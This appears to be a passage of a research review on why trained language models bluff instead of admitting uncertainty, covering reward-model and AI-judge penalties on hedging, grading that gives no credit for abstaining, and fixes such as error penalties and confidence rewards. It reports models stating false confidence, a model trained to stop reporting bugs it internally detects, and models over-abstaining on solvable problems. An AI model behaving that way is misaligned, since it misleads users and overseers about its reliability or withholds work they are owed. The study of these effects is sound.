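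The experiment used small groups playing a game with one kind of question, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. Players also decided whether to rely on answers rather than rating them. Even so, the experiment shows that people can learn to treat an accurate hedge as useful information if they find out which answers were right, which raters often don't.

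## How reward models and AI judges score uncertainty

During training, a reward model scores far more answers than any rater reads. The effect of the raters' mild dislike of hedging therefore depends on what the reward model learned from it. The model might penalize hedges as much as the raters did, or more heavily. AI judges could also penalize hedging independently of the raters.

### What one hedge does to a score

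Fein and colleagues tested whether five publicly available reward models follow their ranking, in which a hedge may lower the rating of a right answer but must not lower the rating of a wrong one. Three come from the developer Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and all four were near the top of a public leaderboard. The open-source project OpenAssistant released the fifth in 2023, and it is older and much weaker. The questions covered school arithmetic, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer came in two versions, such as "The answer is 42" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42."

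All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When the right answer was hedged, they picked it over an unhedged wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The table shows simple averages over the four sets of questions, before and after Fein and colleagues' repair.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat plain wrong answer: before | After | Hedged right answer beat plain wrong answer: before | After |
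|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 53% | 74% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 28% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 52% | 75% |
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 46% | 40% | 49% |

Before the repair, no model did much better than chance at choosing a hedged right answer over a plain wrong one, and three did worse. Hedging the right answer lowered the OpenAssistant model's accuracy by only 9 points, but that model was already at chance when both answers were plain. The penalty also varied by subject. In arithmetic, the larger Skywork models preferred a hedged wrong answer at most 3% of the time. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the Allen Institute's model preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time, the only such exception in the study.

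A sensible scorer would penalize a hedge less when it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Skywork Llama model barely made this distinction. On questions where it ranked the right answer above the wrong one, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the subject. On questions where it got the ranking wrong, the range was 87% to 100%.

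These percentages don't show that the penalty is large. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so if nothing else differed, even a tiny penalty would put the plain version ahead every time. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of the penalty's size, because there the penalty had to outweigh whatever difference the model scored between right and wrong answers. Fein and colleagues also didn't test the same pairs on people, who might choose the plain version nearly every time too if they had no other reason to choose.

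### Taking the hedge out of the score

The repair doesn't require training the reward model again. It relies on the fact that a reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes its score from the final list. The steps are:

1. Run the reward model on several hundred questions, each with a hedged and a plain version of the same answer.
2. Average the final activations for the hedged versions and for the plain ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for hedging.
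3. For a new answer with activations h, measure how far h extends along p and subtract that part: h′ = h − (p·h)p.
4. Compute the score from h′ instead of h.

Suppose the list of activations had only two numbers, one that rises with hedging and one that rises with quality, and the score was quality minus hedging. A hedged right answer with a hedging value of 3 and a quality value of 4 would score 1, while a plain wrong answer with values of 0 and 2 would score 2. Setting the hedging value to zero would raise the right answer's score to 4 and leave the wrong answer's at 2. Real activations don't separate hedging from quality so cleanly, but in the experiment the average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero.

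The repaired models' preference for the plain version also depended more on whether they could rank the right answer above the wrong one. They preferred the plain version on average 59% to 72% of the time when they could, and 33% to 48% of the time when they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at 70.1% after the repair.

Subtracting too much of the direction for confidence can make a reward model worse at matching confidence to correctness. In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how closely the label each reward model favored matched whether the answer was right. For one Skywork model, subtracting the direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting one and a half times as much reduced it to almost zero. The Allen Institute's model improved when they subtracted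 half and got worse when they subtracted all of it. A preference for confidence may partly reflect a real ability to recognize right answers, in which case the subtraction removes some of that ability too.

The same method failed to correct the models' preference for agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred a reply that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they had judged correctly without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced their preference for agreeing with users who were right, or caused other problems. The boss Prendergast describes has a similar difficulty, because an employee may agree on good evidence or just to please.

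Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the repaired reward model, so the study doesn't show what one would learn from it. The hedging test used a single hedge. Every reply in the test contained an answer, so the results don't cover replies that decline to answer.

### Earlier tests of reward models

Zhou and colleagues had tested the same OpenAssistant model two years earlier. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" with replies that began with one of 30 common openings. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86.

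By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful wording predicts that a rater would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. In the human choices and other preference data used to train this reward model, plain text beat hedged text only about 54.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.18. Taken at face value, the reward model's penalty was more than 30 times as large as the one in its training data.

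However, the replies Zhou and colleagues tested were only opening phrases, such as "I think it's", without the name of a capital city. A reward model trained on finished answers may score such fragments erratically. Tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that this matters, because with complete answers the same model scored the unhedged wrong version higher only about two thirds of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since the two tests also used different questions and hedges. Zhou and colleagues' result is good evidence that one old model penalized hedging, but poor evidence of how much.

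In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models score complete answers with numerical confidence attached. They took pairs of answers from an earlier version of RewardBench, added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and attached random scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When the same answer appeared with a high score and with a low one, reward models clearly preferred the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the models chose the worse one much more often than they had without the scores.

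Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to correct this. The first further trains the reward model on the chosen and rejected answers from each pair, each in a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. It trains the model to score the chosen answer higher with high confidence than with low, and the rejected answer higher with low confidence than with high.

The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the language model trains. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. With confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the adjustment is

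γ = 0.5 × |score| × (s − 0.5)

The method adds γ if the answer scored at or above the running average and subtracts γ otherwise. Suppose the average is 1.5. An answer that scores 2 is adjusted to 2.4 if the model stated a confidence of 9 out of 10, and to 1.7 if it stated 2 out of 10. An answer that scores 1 is adjusted to 0.8 at a confidence of 9 and to 1.15 at a confidence of 2. High confidence therefore raises the score only when the answer scored at or above the average.

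Both methods mostly reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. When a version of Llama 3 reasoned step by step through school arithmetic, the first method had a calibration error of 19 points, compared with 26 for ordinary training, and accuracy rose from 74% to 77%. But neither method checks whether answers are correct. One treats the chosen answer as correct, and the other relies on the reward model's score. If raters miss most errors in assertive text, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, both methods could teach a model to be confident in those errors.

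### Why a reward model might enlarge the penalty

If hedging were the only difference between answers, a reward model fitted to a 55–45 preference should learn a reward gap of about 0.2. In real data, hedged answers may also be wrong or unhelpful more often. A reward model that can't check facts can predict preferences better by treating hedges as a sign of these faults, but it will then also give lower scores to good answers that hedge. Students used the same confidence heuristic to judge financial advisers. None of these studies tested whether this heuristic explains the reward models' scores, though it would fit the finding that the penalty barely depends on what the reward model can judge.

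Reward models can also learn a preference from a small amount of data and apply it well beyond the original subject. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned one of the Skywork reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, with the harmful advice marked as the better answer. The model then preferred harmful advice in 88% of new pairs from eight fields, up from 0%. Training the underlying language model on the same pairs raised its share only from 25% to 67%, though the measures differ because the reward model gives scores and the language model gives probabilities. The experiment also tested harmful advice, not hedging.

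What a reward model learns also depends on whose choices it is trained on. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers compared a reward model trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users with one trained on the choices of experts who knew the company's policies better. To find out what each had learned, they trained a language model to write grading instructions for an AI judge. The language model earned more reward the more closely the judge's choices matched those of the reward model being studied.

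The instructions for the ordinary users' reward model favored a confident tone that confirmed the user's view, and concrete content even if it contained minor inaccuracies. They warned that the model may penalize a refusal to guess when the user has invited speculation. The instructions for the experts' reward model ranked a short refusal above an invented answer, and a well-chosen question above a partial answer based on a guess.

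This suggests that learning from comparisons doesn't have to produce a penalty for admitting doubt. But the two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come only from their preferences. The written instructions are also approximate. An AI judge following the ones for ordinary users agreed with the reward model on about 76% of pairs.

### AI judges

An AI judge has no fitted score for hedging, but its verdicts can still depend on wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five AI judges in two tasks. In the first, the judge saw a correct reference answer and decided whether another answer matched it. In the second, the judge decided which of two answers was correct without a reference. The table gives the first task's results for correct answers written by GPT-4, and the second task's results when the wrong answer was worded plainly.

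| AI judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Hedged | Right answer chosen over a wrong one: plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

People who had the reference answer judged hedged and plain answers almost equally accurately, but on the first task every AI judge except GPT-4 Turbo penalized hedging. GPT-4o, a newer model, rejected about a quarter of the correct hedged answers even though it had the reference answer. Part of the reason may be that some hedges were close to abstentions. A judge that reads "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" literally could conclude that the reply gives no answer.

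In the second task, every judge lost accuracy when the right answer contained a hedge, and the less capable judges lost the most. This task is closer to how preference data are produced, and its results resemble those for reward models. Some changes to the judges' prompts helped, but none solved the problem.

The penalty can reverse a comparison between models. When Llama 3 70B compared GPT-4o's answers with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added words of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. A developer using this judge to choose between a candid model and a weaker, more assertive one could easily pick the weaker one. But all five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

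*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B rated replies that gave no answer with how Chatbot Arena users rated them. The AI judges rated policy refusals significantly more favorably than users did, but this was not true of replies that declined because the model lacked the ability or the information to answer, such as real-time data.

Replacing users with these judges would therefore reduce the penalty for policy refusals, but not for admissions that the model can't answer. A developer who saw refusals score better overall might wrongly conclude that the AI judges also penalize "I don't know" less than users do.

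### How training magnifies a small preference

The earlier calculation of how training amplifies a small preference assumed that the reward model reproduced the raters' preferences exactly. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, and the rule used in that calculation follows from this objective.

Suppose a model can give an answer in only two versions, hedged and plain, with rewards r_h and r_p. It starts by hedging a share q₀ of the time and ends by hedging a share q. The quantity that training maximizes is then

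q·r_h + (1 − q)·r_p − β[q·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The part in square brackets is the drift. It is zero when q equals q₀ and grows as they separate. Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives the best value of q:

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^(−(r_p − r_h)/β)

With any number of possible answers, the same reasoning makes each answer's final probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β).

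If raters choose the plain version 55% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. A model that initially hedges 20% of its answers has odds of 0.25 in favor of hedging. With β at 0.1, training multiplies these odds by e^(−2), or about 0.13, so the model ends up hedging about 3% of its answers. With β at 0.05, it ends up hedging about 0.5%.

The odds of raters choosing the hedged version were 45 to 55, or 0.82. If β were 1, training would multiply the model's odds of hedging by 0.82 once, and the model would still hedge 17% of its answers. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 0.82 ten times.

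Puri and Prakash used a β of 0.1 when they trained language models by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model and uses β in the same way. But the value means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

If the reward model has already enlarged the penalty, the two effects multiply. With a gap of 1 instead of 0.2 and β at 0.1, the model would hedge fewer than one in 80,000 answers. Like the earlier figures, this one describes the optimum and is not a forecast.

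A uniform penalty also makes plain answers less informative. Suppose half of the model's answers are wrong, and it initially hedges 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. At first, 44% of its plain answers are wrong. After training with a gap of 0.2 and β at 0.1, it hedges about 5% of the wrong answers and 1.5% of the right ones, and 49% of its plain answers are wrong. The remaining hedges are slightly better warnings, because a larger share of them are on wrong answers, but they are so rare that a user can hardly rely on an answer just because it has no hedge.

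### Confidence before and after training

A model's confidence can mean how certain its wording sounds, the number it states when asked how confident it is, or the probability it assigns to its answer. Training can affect these three differently.

The clearest evidence on verbal expressions of uncertainty comes from Zhou and colleagues, who gave their exam questions to versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Versions not yet trained on human feedback expressed doubt more often than certainty, and versions trained on it did the opposite. This fits the prediction that training on ratings teaches models to withhold expressions of doubt. But the models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers change other things between versions besides the feedback.

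Leng and colleagues found a similar change in the confidence scores that models state. Models gave a wide range of scores on commonsense questions before preference training, but their scores clustered near the top of the scale afterward.

The paper's own training runs are more informative because they changed one thing at a time. Contrary to the paper's summary of its results, ordinary reinforcement learning left Llama 3 with lower calibration error than the starting model in nine of 12 tests, probably in part because accuracy had improved. When the training prompts asked for a confidence score and the uncorrected reward model graded the replies, calibration error was higher than in the starting model in nine of the 12 tests. A bias toward high confidence should have this effect once the model can state its confidence during training.

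Researchers can follow the probabilities most closely in Tulu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers published a version from each stage of training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted wrong answers that the 8-billion-parameter model gave with high confidence, keeping the length of answers nearly constant:

| Stage | What the model learned from | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
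| Base model | Predicting text | 0.28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 1.16% |
| DPO | Preference pairs | about 2.8% |
| Final model | Rewards from automatic checks of answers | 3.83% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common over the three training stages. The largest increase, about 1.6 percentage points, came in the DPO stage, which trains on preference pairs. (The DPO figure is calculated from the report that the final figure was 37% higher.) This fits the idea that preferences reward confidence. But more than half of the total increase came from the other two stages, which don't compare answers, so raters' dislike of doubt can't explain that part. A count of errors also doesn't show whether the model became more confident in its right answers.

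*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) included right answers and covered four families of open models, among them Tulu 3. On 500 multiple-choice questions, Moon subtracted each model's accuracy from the average probability it gave to the option it chose. This measure of overconfidence rose by 9.3 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with increases in all four families. Accuracy hardly changed, so the rise came mostly from the models giving higher probabilities to the options they chose.

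Most of the rise was reversible. Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number, called a temperature, which makes them all more or less extreme without changing their order. With this rescaling, the models had about the same calibration error before and after preference training, and their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The models seem to have kept most of their information about which answers were doubtful. Moon also found that overconfidence on these questions didn't predict how well a model decided when to abstain. When the instructions gave credit for abstaining, scores improved over the same stages in all four model families.

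Other measures of uncertainty give different results for the same model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked versions of Tulu 3 200 questions, ten times each, and counted the distinct answers to each question. The average was 9.5 for the base model and 9.3 for the final one, a difference that could be chance. This measure showed almost no change in uncertainty, even though the model's confident errors had multiplied.

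*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence. After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence before reasoning was a poor guide, but its confidence in its completed reasoning was the most useful of any method tested. With another method, OPD, wrong lines of reasoning could get more confidence than right ones.

Later training can undo some of the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers used different methods to train copies of a small Qwen model on the same data. The model had already been through reinforcement learning. The copy trained by supervised fine-tuning had an average calibration error of only 3.4 percentage points. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than that of the copy trained by further reinforcement learning.

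## Automatic grading that gives "I don't know" no credit

Tulu 3's confident errors also increased in the last stage of its training, when a program checked the model's answers and rewarded the right ones. That suggests another explanation for bluffing, one that doesn't require anyone to dislike doubt. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

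### Why guessing wins

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Nature* that guessing never scores worse than abstaining under this grading, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. A model that guessed the birthdays of 1,000 strangers at random would get about three right and 997 wrong, but it would still have higher accuracy than a model that said "I don't know" every time. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff on written exams, except that students also learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be useful.

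A model can have higher accuracy than another and still make far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and didn't answer the rest. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

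When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its extra guesses added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from four public leaderboards to find out how common such scoring is. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". Two of the nine, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without that option. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a fix that doesn't work.

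The tenth, WildBench, has AI judges grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A judge following them could score "I don't know" below an invented answer. Some less prominent tests do treat "I don't know" as correct, for example when a question says that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene of a bombing and asks who likely planted the bomb.

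The survey shows which scores get attention, but not how they affect models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but the article doesn't test it, and GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a model that abstains often even though abstaining lowers its accuracy.

Grading also doesn't explain where the false answers come from. Kalai and colleagues prove that learning to predict text produces errors even when the text contains none. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, a model's rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear many times. Human ratings and automatic grading are rival explanations for why later training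 doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" instead.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors is an old remedy. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question also state how errors and abstentions are scored, which they call an open rubric. In their main version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention some amount in between, such as 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, and 0 for an abstention, so the incentive is the same as with a three-point penalty for errors.

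They tried this on four models with SimpleQA. They also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors cost 1 point, no rule stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
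| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With a one-point penalty, the check helps all four whether or not the question states the penalty, so even a hidden penalty changes which version a developer should prefer. Even without the check, stating the penalty in the prompt raised every model's score.

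The models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, with one exception, but they didn't abstain enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions leaves out hedges such as "I would guess".

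Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models hardly responded to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, and told them that each error would deduct 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and gets 90% right averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

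Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewarded any answer over none. That may be too strong, since the four models in the *Nature* article did respond somewhat to prompts. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, and any of these could explain the different results.

### Abstaining more without following the rule

A model that abstains more when given a rule may not be following the rule. Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, varying the threshold separately from the way the prompt offered abstention. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line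 and by 5.5 points without it.

One possible reason is that the models couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right, so Moon supplied the probability. For example, the prompt might state that a candidate answer was 70% likely to be correct and set the threshold at 50% or 90%. The model then only had to compare two numbers to decide whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04.

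These are small models, and larger ones may do better. But in other research that Moon describes, GPT-4o made the opposite error, abstaining on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. If an evaluation reported only the abstention rate, readers could mistake either error for good judgment.

### Putting the penalty into training

Penalties have much larger effects when they are part of the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues used a method they call reinforced hesitation to train copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a 1-point penalty, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2%.

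On harder mathematics problems, a larger Qwen model got about 89% right and 11.4% wrong without a penalty. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors, to 6.25%, and reduced right answers by only about one per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 reduced errors further, to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Compared with a penalty of 1, that is 3.5 fewer errors and about 25 fewer right answers per 100 problems, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

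Training one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated was less successful. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. Stating the rules in the prompt may therefore have only a weak effect on abstention, even when training includes them.

Too large a penalty can also make a model always abstain, as a penalty of 20 did on the logic puzzles. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested when this happens by training a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics for 100 steps, with penalties above and below the break-even value, at which answering and abstaining earn the same on average. Before this training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

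| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Runs | Problems on which the trained model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 1 | about 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% in both |

The training method explains this pattern. For each problem, the model writes eight replies, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. At a penalty of 9.4, answers initially earned 0.70 − 0.30 × 9.4, or about −2.1 points on average, so abstentions usually scored above average and became more common. At a penalty of 2.9, answers also earned slightly less than 0 at first, but the model's accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, and answering then scored better on average than abstaining. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering.

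The models trained with the highest penalty abstained even on problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Those trained with lower penalties still answered most of the problems on which their chance of success was too low to justify answering. The penalty therefore had more effect on how often the model answered than on how well it judged which problems it could solve. A developer who trains a model not to bluff can end up with one that says "I don't know" to problems it can solve.

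Bottman and Oblomkov also show that automatic rewards can teach bluffing directly. They asked a model whether short programs contained bugs. Calling a program correct always earned 0.3 points, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. In one run, reporting a bug earned 0.388 points if the model gave an example that exposed it. The model's examples worked 73.5% of the time, so an honest report earned 0.285 points on average, slightly less than calling the program correct. Before training, the model identified 66% of the faulty programs. After 20 training steps, it called none of them faulty.

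The experiment deliberately rewarded a claim that the checker couldn't confirm, so it doesn't show how often real training does this. But it involved no human rater. In a related logic task, the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff still differed between true and false claims. The models had stopped reporting the difference, much as an employee can know about a problem and stay silent.

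### Rewarding accurate confidence

With a fixed penalty, someone has to decide before training how heavily to penalize errors. Another method has the model state its confidence and rewards it when that confidence is accurate. One measure of this accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, as in the example of the two financial advisers. The outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better.

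Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, its Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16 when it is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.24. If it states 90%, the two scores are 0.01 and 0.81, for an average of 0.33. If it claims certainty, the average is 0.40. The model gets the lowest, and therefore best, average by stating its real chance of being right.

Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) combines the score with a reward for being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and training subtracts the Brier score, a model that is right with probability p and states p earns an average of p − p(1 − p) = p². That average rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right and state its confidence honestly. With a 60%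 chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.36 points if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

This method rewards accurately hedged answers. Users can then make the model abstain by discarding answers below a confidence threshold they choose. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics. The methods did equally well when scoring did not penalize errors, but models trained with fixed penalties scored higher when it did.

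Applying a threshold outside the model has limits as well. Moon took models' estimates of whether their own answers were right, adjusted them using graded examples, and discarded answers whose adjusted estimates fell below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this clearly beat asking models to say "I abstain" when the graded examples came from the same set of questions. When the examples came from a different trivia dataset, it did worse than that request at a threshold of 75%.

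### Which explanation fits which questions

On factual questions, both explanations predict too few abstentions, but they differ on hedged answers. A program that compares the final answer with an answer key gives "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1648" the same credit as "1648". Right-or-wrong grading therefore pushes a model to answer but not to drop the hedge, while raters and reward models that mark down hedges do push it to drop them. The difference is less clear when an AI judge does the grading, because most of the judges tested in 2024 rejected some right answers because of a hedge.

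Human ratings are a more likely explanation for the loss of hedges in older models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, because developers widely adopted rewards from automatic answer checks only later. The rise in overconfidence that Moon measured between fine-tuning and preference training is also hard to attribute to grading against answer keys.

Automatic grading is a more likely explanation for why models rarely say "I don't know." Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding models for declining them restored the refusals. But automatic rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the small model in *Honesty Is a Race* abstained on only 2% of problems before the paper's own reinforcement learning began.

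An open-ended question, such as whether to accept a job in another city, has no answer key, so automatic checks put no direct pressure on the reply. If models also bluff on such questions, the cause is more likely to be human ratings, AI judges with instructions like WildBench's, or a habit carried over from questions with keys. Some habits do carry over within a task. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model only on faulty programs, with a higher reward for finding bugs, it ended up calling every correct program faulty as well. These experiments don't show whether a habit of guessing in mathematics carries over to advice.

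The two explanations are hard to separate when raters judge factual answers without checking them, because a rater who misses most errors creates nearly the same incentive to guess as a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

One experiment could help to apportion the blame. Researchers would train four copies of the same model on the same factual questions:

- The first would learn from an answer key with no penalty for errors.
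- The second would learn from the key with a penalty.
- The third would learn from a reward model fitted to human choices.
- The fourth would learn from that reward model after researchers had removed its penalty for hedging and abstaining.

They would then count abstentions and hedges separately, on factual and open-ended questions, and compare the copies at similar accuracy. If grading is the main cause, the first copy should abstain much less than the second but hedge about as often as it did before training. If ratings are the main cause, the third should lose its hedges on both kinds of question and the fourth should keep more of them. A large loss of hedges in the first copy would be evidence against this way of separating the effects of grading and ratings.

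Even a clear result would show only what effect each kind of reward can have. How much each contributed to a particular commercial model's behavior also depends on how much the model was trained with each, and on whether its developer rejected more candid versions because they scored lower on accuracy. Developers could check for the latter by comparing how often the released and rejected versions abstained.

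## Rater instructions and rating designs that reward admitted uncertainty

If a penalty for admitted doubt starts with raters, developers can try to remove it before a reward model learns it. They can change what they tell raters, what they show them, which replies raters may leave unjudged, or how ratings turn into rewards. Most of these designs are still proposals when it comes to how human raters treat doubt. The closest thing to a direct test is the small experiment in which people who could see the right answer judged hedged replies about as accurately as plain ones, but they weren't asked which they preferred.

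### Telling raters to reward humility

Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers to reward "epistemic humility" (openness about the limits of one's knowledge). They later noticed that the trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions. For example, they thought a pumpkin hit directly by a high-speed cannonball would probably explode, but when they asked the model what would happen, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It listed complications such as the cannonball's density, and ended with outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it.

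They suspected that the instruction was partly responsible. Contractors who followed it may have favored hedged answers in general, and the reward model would then have learned to favor them too. Suppose the instruction moves raters from choosing the plain version 55% of the time to choosing the hedged version 55% of the time. In the earlier calculation, with β at 0.1, the preference for plain answers took a model from hedging 20% of its answers down to 3%. The preference for hedged answers would take the same model up to about 65%.

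The suspicion rests on a few examples picked to illustrate mistakes, not on a comparison of raters with and without the instruction. The habit could also have started with the example answers that contractors wrote, which the model learned from before any ranking. Zhou and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt. They used exam questions, however, and a model can be vague about pumpkins and still sound sure of itself in an exam, so the two observations could both be true. If so, the instruction would have added hedges in the wrong places.

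A result on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to draw out common myths, is more encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues added a prompt telling models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The InstructGPT models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies instead of confident falsehoods, more often than the original GPT-3 did. Training on these ratings at least hadn't destroyed the models' ability to abstain on request, though nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the line about humility.

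Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations. Raters were then to prefer the more truthful and harmless reply unless the other was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not involve a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. This rule penalizes errors more heavily where they do more damage.

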